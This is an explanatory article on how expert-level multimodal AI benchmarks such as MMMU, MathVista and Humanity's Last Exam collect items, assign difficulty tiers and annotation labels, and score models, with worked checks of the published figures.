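# Difficulty tiers and annotation sources in expert-level multimodal benchmarks

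## How an exam for AI models is built, labelled and scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many AI models under the same rules so that they can compare the results. A multimodal benchmark includes material other than text, usually images. Expert-level benchmarks take their questions from college courses or research. A model might have to make a diagnosis from a breast scan or work out a voltage from a circuit diagram. Three of the best-known benchmarks of this kind are MMMU, a college exam in 30 subjects; MathVista, a set of math questions about pictures; and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), for which academics around the world wrote questions at the edge of their fields.

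Anyone who builds such an exam must decide which questions count as hard, and which people or software will write the questions, supply the correct answers and sort the questions into categories. These three exams differ greatly in those choices, which affect what a score on each exam means.

### One question, from collection to score

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023), short for Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning, describes how questions got into its exam. Each item consists of a question, its image, any answer options, and a reference answer.

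One of the sample items that Yue and colleagues print is about a transistor. The text asks for $V_{CE}$, the voltage between the transistor's collector and its emitter, and tells the solver to neglect $V_{BE}$, the small voltage between base and emitter. It contains no numbers. The supply voltages and the resistances appear only in the circuit diagram, so a model has to read the diagram before it can calculate anything. The reference answer is 3.75, and a short explanation comes with it:

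$$I_E = \frac{V_{EE}}{R_E} = \frac{5\ \text{V}}{4\ \text{k}\Omega} = 1.25\ \text{mA}$$

$$V_{CE} = V_{CC} - I_E R_L = 10\ \text{V} - (1.25\ \text{mA})(5\ \text{k}\Omega) = 3.75\ \text{V}$$

To collect items like this, Yue and colleagues recruited more than 50 university students, some of them co-authors, who searched textbooks, lecture materials and online sources in their own subjects and wrote new questions where necessary. The students were told to prefer questions whose answers appeared elsewhere, at the back of the textbook or in a separate document, because of concerns about contamination. If a question appeared next to its answer in a model's training data, a correct response may show only that the model memorised the page.

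For every item, the student filled in a structured file with fields for the question, the options, the correct answer, the type of image, the difficulty and an explanation, though only about 18% of items have an explanation. The transistor item has no options because it is one of the exam's 689 open questions. The other 94% of questions are multiple-choice. For example, a marketing item shows a graph of survey data from the polling company Gallup and offers four probabilities as answers.

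The reference answers for all the items form the answer key. The labels attached to an item are its metadata. For the transistor question, they are Electronics (subject), Analog electronics (subfield), Diagrams (image type) and Hard (difficulty). Hard is a difficulty tier, a named band to which a person assigns an item. In MMMU, the paper's authors assigned the tiers. After the students had collected about 13,000 questions, the authors removed duplicates, corrected formatting and typing errors, and sorted the remaining questions into very easy, easy, medium and hard. They then discarded the very easy questions, roughly a tenth of the total.

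The model receives the image and the text and writes a response, which may run to several paragraphs of working. A scoring program then looks for the final answer, using text patterns that Yue and colleagues wrote to pick out numbers and concluding phrases. If the program finds 3.75, it marks the transistor item correct. If it finds nothing usable, it marks an open question wrong, but for a multiple-choice question it picks an option at random, so an unreadable response can still be marked correct.

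Other teams use a language model for this step. *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to extract the short answer from the long response. In a trial on 200 responses, GPT-4 did this correctly more than 99.5% of the time. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used another OpenAI model, o3-mini, to compare the response with the key, accepting equivalent forms such as a decimal in place of a fraction.

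The usual score is accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. Yue and colleagues count every item equally (micro-averaging), so disciplines with more items have more influence on the score. MMMU's test set has 2,784 items in technology and engineering but only 947 in the humanities and social sciences. GPT-4V, the strongest model they tested themselves in 2023, got 41.7% of the technology and engineering items right, 76.3% of the humanities and social sciences items, and 55.7% overall. Averaging the six disciplines equally would have given 59.9% for the same responses. Inspect's *MMMU*, a version of the exam in an open library of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports separate accuracies for multiple-choice and open questions instead of a single total.

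Accuracy also doesn't show why a model failed. Yue and colleagues had experts review 150 of GPT-4V's errors. The experts traced 35% to misreading the image, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. Another 2% came from annotation mistakes and 1% from the program that extracts answers.

### Three jobs that go by the name of annotation

In this field, "annotation" can mean writing or collecting an item, determining its correct answer, or attaching labels such as subject and difficulty. These jobs call for different abilities. A student who finds a good circuit problem may copy the answer from the back of the book without checking it. A professor who can solve the problem in a minute may be a poor judge of how hard it is for a sophomore or an AI model. Knowing that experts annotated a benchmark is therefore not very informative unless we also know which job they did.

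Students and the paper's authors collected the questions for MMMU, with the authors contributing about a third. Whoever collected a question also entered its answer. The authors did the final sorting by difficulty.

In HLE, the contributor who wrote each question also supplied the answer, a detailed rationale and the subject label. Phan and colleagues drew on nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. A question went forward to reviewers, who were other people with graduate degrees, only if a panel of leading models had failed to answer it correctly.

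MathVista mixes more annotation sources than either. Lu and colleagues took 5,405 of its items from 28 older datasets, along with their existing answers. Nineteen of those datasets contained general questions about images, so the researchers used simple rules to select questions that had numerical answers or contained words of quantity. Three experts then voted on whether each selected question required mathematical reasoning. Graduate students in science and engineering annotated another 736 questions, which make up three new datasets. Most of the metadata came directly from the source datasets.

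Reused material carries over the habits of the people who made it. Builders of large image collections have often relied on crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a survey of the field by Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), attributes biases in ImageNet to crowdsourcing and cheap annotation. ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million labelled images in which tidy views of a single object are too common.

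| | MMMU | MathVista | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Items | 11,550 | 6,141 | 2,500 public |
| Coverage | 30 college subjects | Mathematical reasoning, from 31 source datasets | Over 100 subjects |
| Items that need an image | All | All | About 14% |
| Multiple-choice items | 94% | 55% | 24% |
| Main source of items | Students and authors, from textbooks and online material | Older datasets | Academics and other specialists |
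| Information on difficulty | Easy, medium and hard tiers | School grade, as metadata | One entry threshold, no tiers |

A researcher can split an MMMU score by difficulty tier to see whether a model fails mainly on the hard items. The nearest equivalent in MathVista is a split by school grade, which may or may not track how hard a question is for a model. HLE items all passed the same entry test, and the dataset does not rank them by difficulty.

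In HLE, 14% of the public items, about 350, need an image, so a model's overall score mostly reflects its performance on text. Phan and colleagues included models that cannot read images and scored them on the text-only questions.

### Guessing, human scores and hidden answers

A raw percentage means little without something to set it against. The lowest reference point is the chance level, the score to expect from random guessing. For an exam of $N$ items it is

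$$\text{chance level} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

where $g_i$ is 1 divided by the number of options for a multiple-choice item, and practically zero for an open one. Yue and colleagues put it at 23.9% for MMMU's test set and 22.1% for the smaller validation set. In HLE, only 24% of items are multiple-choice and those have at least five options, so guessing earns less than 5%. A model with 25% on MMMU has shown almost nothing. The same 25% on HLE would be at least five times the chance level.

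A human baseline is the score a stated group of people gets on the same items as the models, under stated conditions. The group and the conditions vary a lot between benchmarks. MMMU's best human result, 88.6%, comes from college seniors who answered questions in their own subjects and could consult textbooks but not search the internet. MathVista's baseline, 60.3%, comes from online workers with at least a high-school diploma who had 20 minutes for five questions.

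A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer separates them. Phan and colleagues built HLE because leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, a popular text-only exam covering many academic subjects. By the end of 2025, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj were reporting that models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro were rapidly saturating multimodal reasoning benchmarks as well.

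Contamination and tuning can raise scores without any gain in ability, and the standard defence is to divide the items into a public set and a held-out set. Anyone can download the public set with its answers. For the held-out set, the organisers keep back the answers, and sometimes the questions too, and mark the responses themselves. Lu and colleagues published the answers to 1,000 MathVista items and withheld those to the other 5,141. Phan and colleagues released all 2,500 main HLE items and kept a separate private set to check whether models had merely adapted to the public one. MMMU began with 150 development items (worked examples to show a model), 900 validation items and 10,500 test items whose answers stayed on a server. According to the project's code page, MMMU-Benchmark's *MMMU Benchmark*, the team released the test answers too on 12 February 2026, so the test set is no longer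 held out. An older line on the same page still describes those answers as withheld.

Results from before that release give some idea of what a held-out set can reveal. LLaVA-1.6-34B, an open-source model, scored 51.1% on MMMU's public validation set and 44.7% on the test set. Part of that gap comes from the mix of subjects. The validation set has 30 items for every subject, while the test set leans towards science and engineering, where models did worse. Reweighting LLaVA's test results to match the validation set's mix of disciplines raises them to about 46.8%, which leaves more than four points unexplained. The same calculation for GPT-4V gives 58.0%, slightly above the 56.8% it scored on the validation items. Some of LLaVA's higher validation score may be luck, since 900 items is not a large sample. Some may also come from tuning, which would have been legitimate because Yue and colleagues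 offered the validation set for choosing a model's settings. But many developers, including those of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, reported only a validation score.

### Why people read these scores as signs of frontier capability

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and developers want a quick way to show that a new model is one of them. An exam score is easy to produce and compare. People also interpret it as they would a student's mark on a college exam, where a high mark is evidence of skill.

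Yue and colleagues began their argument for MMMU with a ranking of levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Morris and colleagues, in which "Expert AGI" means performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a broad range of tasks. They reasoned that college exams are a natural place to start measuring this because universities already write them to test skilled adults. They concluded that an Expert AGI should do well on MMMU, but that a system that does well on MMMU is not necessarily an Expert AGI, because nobody has established which score corresponds to the 90th percentile and because skilled adults do much besides sit exams.

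Policymakers have to judge risks from AI systems that few of them can examine directly. Phan and colleagues offer HLE as a common reference point for discussing risk and governance. They too note that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

Governments already use scores on question sets to assess AI models. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first reached the institute's expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and later exceeded it by up to 60%. A more direct test is whether people complete a scientific task better with a model's help. The institute has run several such experiments and finds them easy to interpret but slow, expensive and hard to repeat at scale. It considers automated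 question sets harder to interpret, but uses them to keep up with the pace of new models.

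## Difficulty tiers assigned by people: MMMU and later benchmarks

MMMU's easy, medium and hard labels are people's judgments of how difficult the questions are. Several later benchmarks use the same three labels but base them on more definite criteria, such as how many minutes an expert needs or how many steps a solution has. "Hard" therefore means different things on different benchmarks, and how informative a score on hard questions is depends on how the label was assigned.

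### How MMMU's items got their labels

Yue and colleagues started from common university majors and kept 30 subjects in which images regularly carry useful information. They left out law and linguistics because they couldn't find enough suitable questions with images. They looked for duplicates among the questions the students had collected by comparing wording and source URLs, then checked the suspected duplicates by hand. Finally, they sorted the questions by difficulty and removed the very easy ones.

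The paper has no written rubric for this sorting. Its annotation guide calls for questions of "college-level difficulty" and includes a difficulty field for collectors to fill in, but doesn't define the levels. It also doesn't explain what happened when a collector's entry differed from the authors' later judgement. Two of the sample files printed with the guide have no difficulty entry. One is a question about the area of a logo drawn on a grid of one-inch squares. The logo consists of five squares with sides of $\sqrt{2}$ inches, so its area is 10 square inches. A good middle-school student could solve this, so the "college-level" requirement was loose too.

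The MMMU paper also gives no measure of agreement between raters, such as how often two people independently put the same question in the same tier, corrected for chance. The guide describes a second review team and regular audits of random samples, but the paper reports no agreement figure from them. We therefore can't tell how many questions would have changed tier if a different author had sorted them. A dental X-ray could look hard to a computer scientist but routine to a dental student, and the paper doesn't specify whether each of MMMU's more than 20 co-authors sorted only questions from their own field.

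The mix of subjects in each tier may also affect the scores. GPT-4V did far better in the humanities and social sciences than in technology and engineering. If the authors rated engineering questions hard more often than history questions, part of any drop from easy to hard comes from the change in subject. The paper has no table of tiers by subject to check this.

Removing the very easy questions affected every model's overall score. If GPT-4V could have answered 90% of the discarded tenth correctly, keeping those questions would have raised its score from 55.7% to about 59%.

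Of the questions that remained, Yue and colleagues list 28% as easy, 45% as medium and 27% as hard. The test set has 2,946 easy, 4,917 medium and 2,637 hard items, or 28%, 47% and 25%. These figures are hard to reconcile. If both sets are right, about 46% of the 1,050 development and validation items must be hard, nearly twice the share in the test set. With that mix, GPT-4V's test accuracy in each tier would give a validation score of about 50%, but it scored 56.8%. More likely, the percentages and the counts come from different versions of the labels. It is therefore safer to count the labels in the data before splitting a validation score by tier.

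### GPT-4V's lead on easy and hard items

Yue and colleagues published scores by difficulty tier for six models on the test set. All six models are now several generations old, so the scores are of historical interest, but Yue and colleagues also make a claim about advanced models that is worth checking.

| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 76.1 | 55.6 | 31.2 | 55.7 |
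| BLIP-2 FLAN-T5-XXL | 41.0 | 32.7 | 28.5 | 34.0 |
| InstructBLIP-T5-XXL | 40.3 | 32.3 | 29.4 | 33.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 41.3 | 32.7 | 26.7 | 33.6 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 39.4 | 31.9 | 27.6 | 32.9 |
| Fuyu-8B | 28.9 | 27.0 | 26.4 | 27.4 |

Every model scored lower on medium items than on easy ones, and lower still on hard ones, so the authors' difficulty ratings matched the order of difficulty for these models. GPT-4V's lead over the best open-source model shrank from 34.8 points on easy items to 22.9 on medium and 1.8 on hard. Yue and colleagues concluded that the advantage of more advanced models "almost disappears" as tasks become more complex, and suggested that even the best models might be unable to handle expert-level questions.

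This describes those percentages accurately. But the open-source models got 26% to 29% of the hard items right, and the chance level for the whole test set is 23.9%. Another baseline in the paper, which always picks the most frequent option in each subject, gets 25.8%. A weak model's accuracy can't fall much below these levels, however hard the questions are. GPT-4V's accuracy had much more room to drop, so the gap had to narrow.

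One rough way to remove the effect of guessing is to assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random. If $s$ is its score and $g$ the chance level, the share it knows is

$$k = \frac{s - g}{1 - g}$$

By this estimate, GPT-4V could answer about 69% of the easy items and 10% of the hard ones without guessing, compared with 23% and 4% for LLaVA-1.5. GPT-4V's share was about three times LLaVA-1.5's on easy items and about 2.6 times on hard ones, so most of its relative advantage remained. Against InstructBLIP, however, the ratio fell from 3.2 to 1.3. Ratios of such small numbers are unreliable, and the calculation uses one chance level for all three tiers because the paper doesn't give separate ones.

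The scores also depend partly on which questions happened to be included. With 2,637 hard questions, the standard error is about 0.9 points for each score and about 1.3 for the difference between two scores, if we treat them as independent. GPT-4V's 1.8-point lead over InstructBLIP could easily be due to chance, but its 4.5-point lead over LLaVA-1.5 almost certainly isn't.

The MMMU results show that GPT-4V did poorly on the hard items, but not that better models generally lose their advantage as questions get harder. Newer benchmarks suggest they don't. *MM-OptBench* (2026) tests whether models can turn a multimodal problem into a mathematical optimization model. On the first attempt, six general-purpose models averaged 43.4% on easy problems, 30.2% on medium and 15.9% on hard. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 67.6% on the easy problems and 34.7% on the hard ones. Its lead over the average fell only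 from 24 points to 19, while its score rose from 1.6 times the average to 2.2 times.

*LED-BENCH* (2026), a set of questions about large engineering drawings, shows a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol led GPT-5.5 by 22 points on medium questions and 19 on hard ones. *MedMosaic* (2026), a test of 13 models on medical audio, also reports that the gap between strong and weak models persists across all three tiers. These exams differ from MMMU in many ways besides difficulty, but they show that hard questions don't always narrow the gap between models.

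### Two models with the same total

A total score is an average of the tier scores, weighted by the number of items in each tier. With $n$ for the number of items, $s$ for the score, and E, M and H for the tiers,

$$S = \frac{n_E s_E + n_M s_M + n_H s_H}{n_E + n_M + n_H}$$

For GPT-4V this comes to

$$\frac{2946 \times 76.1 + 4917 \times 55.6 + 2637 \times 31.2}{10500} \approx 55.2$$

The published total is 55.7. The same sum reproduces the published totals of the other five models, and GPT-4V's scores by discipline also average to 55.7, so the mistake is probably in its tier scores. A medium score of 56.6 instead of 55.6 would remove the difference, which suggests a one-digit error, though nothing in the paper confirms it. The difference is about 50 items and doesn't affect the argument above.

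Averaging throws information away. Here are two invented models on MMMU's test set.

| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60.9 |
| Model B | 65 | 60 | 58 | 60.9 |

Models A and B would tie on a leaderboard. Model A is reliable on the items labeled easy and close to guessing on those labeled hard, so someone who wanted help with routine coursework would prefer it. Model B is much better on the hard items but gets more than a third of the easy ones wrong. It might have patchy knowledge or trouble with a type of image that is common among easy items, or the labels might have little to do with what is difficult for it.

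Hard items make up only a quarter of the test set, so a model can get a high total score with very little ability on them. A model that got every easy and medium item right and guessed on the hard ones would score about 81%.

For the same reason, a rise in the overall score doesn't show which tier improved. GPT-4o scored 69.1% on the validation set, 12.3 points more than GPT-4V. With the test set's mix of tiers, a gain of that size could come from a 26-point improvement on medium items alone or a 49-point improvement on hard items alone. By June 2024, Yue and colleagues had added dozens of newer results to their main table, but the tier table still covered only six models, none newer than GPT-4V.

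Even researchers who work on difficulty seem to have missed MMMU's results by difficulty tier. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) compare *MDK12-Bench*, their benchmark built from school exams, with earlier benchmarks and mark MMMU as having no evaluation by difficulty.

### Rules that another rater could apply

The obvious remedy for MMMU's missing rubric is to write one. Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *MME-Reasoning*, did so for 1,188 logic questions, including Sudoku grids and chess problems, none of which need knowledge beyond secondary school. They base the tiers on the effort a human expert would need:

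- An easy question has a quick, direct solution that takes the expert up to 2 minutes.
- A medium question takes 2 to 5 minutes, with some reasoning and one or two rounds of trial and reflection.
- A hard question usually takes more than two attempts, or requires aids such as a rough draft or extra lines on a diagram, and the expert may not solve it within 10 minutes.

Under these criteria, 31% of the questions are easy, 39% are medium and 30% are hard. Another team could check the tiers by applying the criteria to the same questions, which nobody can do with MMMU.

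The rules still leave room for judgement. A question that takes an expert seven minutes on the first attempt takes too long to count as medium but doesn't clearly fit the description of hard. The criteria also appear to be estimates, since the annotation guide mentions no timed trials.

More importantly, the time a person needs to solve a problem can be a poor guide to how difficult it is for a machine. A small Sudoku may take a person several minutes, while a short computer program solves it at once. Conversely, reading a picture adds almost nothing to a person's solving time in most cases, yet more than a third of the GPT-4V errors that experts reviewed for MMMU began with the model misreading an image.

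In practice, the tiers tracked difficulty for the models that Yuan and colleagues tested. They report that accuracy fell markedly from easy to hard questions. Models trained to reason at length before answering also wrote more on harder questions. The increase reached 5,000 tokens (word fragments) for OpenAI's o4-mini and 3,000 for ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL. It stayed below 300 for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, which don't reason at such length. The highest overall score on the benchmark was 60.2%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode.

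*MAMath-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) rates difficulty by the number of steps in a solution, which avoids having to estimate how long an expert would take. The benchmark compares single models with groups of models working together on math problems. The paper divides each reference solution into milestones, which are self-contained steps with starting conditions, the rule or theorem applied, and an intermediate result. Easy problems have 1 to 3 milestones, medium problems 4 to 6, and hard problems 6 to 20. Eight graduate students reviewed the breakdowns in pairs, without knowing where the problems came from, and two professors settled the disagreements.

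This procedure is more careful than MMMU's, but the bands overlap at six, so step count alone can't determine the tier of a six-step problem. The hard band is also very wide. The count also depends on which solution is used, since a clever solver may need three steps where the reference solution has eight. Wang and colleagues recorded more than one valid solution for 63 of the 800 problems with difficulty labels.

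A long solution isn't necessarily difficult. A strong student can easily do ten additions in a row but may fail a problem that needs one unfamiliar theorem. Wang and colleagues tried to remove problems that were laborious but logically simple. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a text-only exam on Indian financial regulation whose annotators also set the tiers by counting reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only 3 of the 12 models. The paper treats this as evidence against the labels and lists it as a limitation of the benchmark.

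### What else changes along with the tier

Comparing tiers isolates the effect of difficulty only if the easy and hard items are otherwise alike, and they rarely are. In MAMath-Bench, all 200 easy problems are text only. Two thirds of the medium problems come as images or as text with images, and two thirds of the hard ones come as images or as audio with images. GPT-5.4 scored highest on both the text problems and the image problems, but it solved 79.7% of the former and only 35.7% of the latter. A simple comparison of tiers would therefore mix the effect of input format with that of mathematical difficulty.

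Wang and colleagues noticed this and compared the tiers on text-only problems. Most systems scored lower on each harder tier, and groups of models did no better than strong single models on the harder problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, however, did better on hard problems than on medium ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may be particularly strong at complex mathematics, or that the tiers cover different areas of mathematics. The difference could also be due to chance, since only 100 medium and 100 hard problems are text-only, giving each score a standard error of up to 5 points.

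Subjects can differ even when every item has passed the same difficulty threshold. *MMSciBench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses high-school math and physics questions in Chinese that schoolteachers had rated from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). It includes only the 4,482 questions rated 0.7 or above. Those ratings reflect a teacher's standards for a high-school course, so a question rated hard here could well count as easy or very easy on MMMU's scale.

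Because of the cut-off, all the scores are for questions at the top of the teachers' scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first with 63.8%, and GPT-4o got 50.9%. GPT-4o answered 56.9% of the physics questions correctly but only 36.0% of the math questions, so questions with similar ratings may not be equally difficult in both subjects.

Part of that gap comes from the format. Four in ten of the math questions are open, against about one in six in physics, and open questions are harder for models. On multiple-choice questions alone, GPT-4o still scored 61.2% in physics and 44.5% in math. Images may explain some of the rest, since they accompany 34% of the multiple-choice questions in math and 17% in physics. Whatever the causes, questions rated 0.7 were not equally hard for GPT-4o in the two subjects. The ratings are teachers' judgements expressed as decimals, so the step from 0.7 to 0.8 may not be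 as large as the step from 0.8 to 0.9, and math and physics teachers may use the scale differently.

### When scores fail to fall from easy to hard

MDK12-Bench is the largest of these collections, with 141,320 questions from real school exams in six subjects, about 45% of them with images. Each question has a difficulty label as well as a grade level. The paper's data description doesn't explain who set the difficulty labels or by what standard. An earlier paper on the same project, also called *MDK12-Bench* (2025), describes difficulty levels that run "from primary school to 12th grade", which conflates difficulty with grade. A routine question for 17-year-olds can require more knowledge than a competition puzzle for 11-year-olds and still be easier for someone who has taken the course.

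Zhou and colleagues tested 13 models on a subset with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions. Accuracy was on average 8.3 points lower on hard questions than on easy ones, a much smaller gap than GPT-4V's 45 points on MMMU.

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the relevant facts alongside each question. This raised accuracy by 6.9 points on easy exams, 6.0 on medium and 2.1 on hard. The smaller gain on hard exams suggests that missing facts were less of a problem there, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was reasoning.

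The averages hide many cases in which a model scored higher on a harder tier. OpenAI's o1 scored 56.2% on easy math questions, 50.1% on medium and 58.2% on hard. In biology it scored 59.7%, 81.1% and 55.7%. GPT-4o's biology scores rose slightly with each tier. Across 13 models and six subjects, scores fell both from easy to medium and from medium to hard in only 48 of 78 cases. This happened for 12 of the 13 models in physics, but for only five in geography and five in information science. The "hard" label therefore seems reasonable for physics questions in this collection but nearly useless for geography questions.

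Audio benchmarks show the same weakness. *Think Smart, Not Hard* (2025) found that 727 of 1,000 expert-labelled questions changed tier when regraded by how many of four models answered them correctly.

Accuracy depended more on the age of the exam than on the difficulty label. Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy was 12.6 points lower on the newest exams than on the oldest, with a similar decline in all three tiers. They attribute the decline to concepts and phrasing in new exams that were rare in the models' training data. Contamination may also contribute, since older exams have had more time to end up in training data.

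The yearly figures, which cover five of the models and the exams from 2016 to 2025, are less consistent than that summary. Zhou and colleagues give a decline of 11.6 points for the hard tier, but the five models averaged 54.9% on hard questions from 2016 and 52.4% on those from 2025, a fall of only 2.5 points. In between, the average ranged from 41.8% to 65.8%. On the 2025 exams, the models scored about the same on every tier, averaging 51.1% on easy questions, 53.0% on medium and 52.4% on hard. The 2024 averages were still in the expected order, so 2025 may be a fluke. Even so, these models did considerably better on hard questions from 2017 than on easy questions from 2025.

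## Labels taken from source data or assigned by software: MathVista

MathVista's closest equivalent to a difficulty tier is school grade. This label, like most of the questions, came from older datasets. Reusing labels costs far less than paying experts to write them, but the existing labels were made for other purposes. AI models are now an even cheaper source, and they can both rate thousands of questions for difficulty and write new ones.

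### How rules and votes chose the questions

Lu and colleagues began with nine existing datasets of math questions with pictures, including some from their own earlier work. Four of the datasets contain geometry problems, three contain word problems, and two cover college-level science and math. They took at most 400 questions from each, 2,666 in all, and kept any worked solutions that came with them.

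Finding mathematical questions in general-purpose collections took more work. Lu and colleagues reviewed more than 70 datasets of questions about images and chose 19 that included some mathematical ones. A program then picked out questions that had a numerical answer or contained one of more than 50 quantity words, such as "most", "total", "half" and "triangle". This method is quick, but it can also select questions that need no mathematics. For example, "What does this sign mean?" contains the listed word "mean", and "What year did this bridge open?" has a numerical answer.

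The program produced 4,949 candidates, and three experts judged whether each one was mathematical. Under their instructions, a question qualified if it involved numbers or symbols that the solver had to process further, or if it required more complex logic or pattern-finding. Counting objects, reading a number off the image or recalling a date didn't qualify. A majority vote and a limit of 400 questions per dataset cut the pool to 2,739. Because the limit also removed questions, the 2,210 removed in total can't be used as a count of the program's mistakes.

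To measure how well the experts agreed, Lu and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the share of pairs of experts who gave the same answer, averaged over all the questions, and $\bar{P}_e$ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The experts reached 0.775. If they called about half the candidates mathematical, two experts would agree on roughly 89% of them on average. MathVista is better documented in this respect than MMMU, which reports no such figure for its difficulty tiers. But this agreement was about whether a question was mathematical, not how hard it was.

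The graduate students' new questions fill gaps in the reused material. IQTest has 228 puzzle questions, FunctionQA has 400 questions about graphs of functions, and PaperQA has 107 about figures from research papers released in August 2023. These add up to 735, one short of the stated total of 736. Three reviewers annotated each new dataset independently. They disagreed on the answers to only 6 questions, which the whole team settled by discussion.

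Lu and colleagues report no such triple annotation for the answers to the 5,405 reused questions, although they mention several quality checks without describing them. One of their printed examples is a question about the sum of the two visible numbers on some players' jerseys. The answer key gives 3, from 2 + 1. Text-recognition software found only one number, 21, and GPT-4V added 21 and 8. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the question is ambiguous, but a model that reads the picture differently is still marked wrong.

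### What the label check covered

MathVista's metadata include each item's source, task, image type, grade level and the kinds of mathematical reasoning it requires. The seven kinds are arithmetic, statistical, algebraic, geometric, scientific, logical and numerical common sense. An item can require more than one, and the average is 1.45.

Software assigned these reasoning labels from details of the source datasets. For instance, Lu and colleagues list all four geometry datasets under geometry and algebra, and all six collections of everyday photographs under arithmetic and numerical common sense. Comparing scores by reasoning type therefore partly means comparing datasets.

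To check the software's labels, experts labelled 1,000 items by hand. Their set of reasoning types exactly matched the software's for 94.1% of the items. Counted separately, 98.79% of the labels matched.

Each item has seven yes-or-no labels, of which only 1.45 on average are positive, so a program that always answered "no" would match about 79% of the labels. That makes the 98.79% match on individual labels less impressive. The 94.1% figure is stricter because it counts an item as correct only if all seven labels match. It is still high, so we can reasonably trust MathVista's reasoning labels.

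The check doesn't support any wider claim about the metadata. An expert and a program can agree that a problem needs geometry even if its reference answer is wrong. Their agreement also doesn't show whether a problem labelled "college" is harder than one labelled "high school".

### School grade as a stand-in for difficulty

MathVista's grade labels are elementary school, high school, college and "not applicable". Lu and colleagues associate elementary school with arithmetic and introductory geometry, high school with algebra, geometry and introductory calculus, and college with calculus, linear algebra and physics. High-school items make up 30.9% of the benchmark, and college items, the level MMMU was meant to test, make up 10.8%. The remaining 58.3% are elementary or have no grade.

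The results by grade from the benchmark's 2023 launch are dated but still a useful test of the label. The online workers who set the human baseline scored 70.4% on elementary items, 58.2% on high-school items and 52.6% on college items, so their accuracy fell as the grade level rose, as expected. The leading models, however, did best on high-school items. GPT-4V scored 61.8% on these, slightly more than the workers, and Google's Bard scored 50.3%. GPT-4V roughly matched the workers on college items and was furthest behind them on elementary ones.

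Lu and colleagues suggest that the models' training data matched the high-school curriculum well but included too little elementary-style material, which has many abstract drawings. The scores by grade may also partly reflect differences between tasks, if elementary items are mostly word problems and high-school items mostly geometry. Of MathVista's five task types, people did best on word problems (73.0%) and worst on geometry (48.4%), while GPT-4V scored 57.5% and 50.5% on the same two. Guessing further complicates the comparison, because random answers on the larger test set score 24.1% in geometry but only 4.5% on word problems, where most answers are open.

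GPT-4V's 3.6-point lead over people on high-school items may also be due to chance. The scores come from MathVista's 1,000 public items, about 310 of which should be at high-school level, so GPT-4V's score has a standard error of nearly 3 points. Still, the results give little reason to use school grade as a measure of difficulty for models.

### Asking a model how hard a question is

If the source data have no useful difficulty label, a benchmark's builders could ask an AI model to supply one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested how well this works on four exams whose difficulty was already known from students' results:

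- 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each answered by more than 300 medical students in trials
- 793 Cambridge questions on English reading comprehension
- 1,338 reading and writing questions from the SAT, a US college admission test
- 1,385 math questions from the SAT

They gave 21 models each question along with its correct answer and asked for a difficulty rating. They then compared the models' ranking of the questions with the ranking from students' results, using Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

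$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and $N$ is the number of items. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Rank correlation with students' results | Medical | Cambridge | SAT reading and writing | SAT math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
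| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Average of 21 models | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

GPT-5 answered about 95% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o judged their difficulty more accurately. The models generally gave ratings within a narrow range and underestimated how hard the questions were.

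Li and colleagues also found that the models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' results. Averaging the ratings of several models doesn't remove errors that they all share. For SAT math, adding more models raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, until weaker models began to lower it. For the medical exam, adding models lowered the correlation from the start.

One likely reason is that the questions that are hard for students differ from those that are hard for models. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. A model that can answer a question correctly has no obvious way to identify it as one that most students would get wrong.

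The difficulty ratings were poor predictors of the models' own mistakes, as well as of difficulty for students. Li and colleagues calculated how often a model had given a higher difficulty rating to a question it got wrong than to one it got right. The average was 56%, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-5 did best, at 67%.

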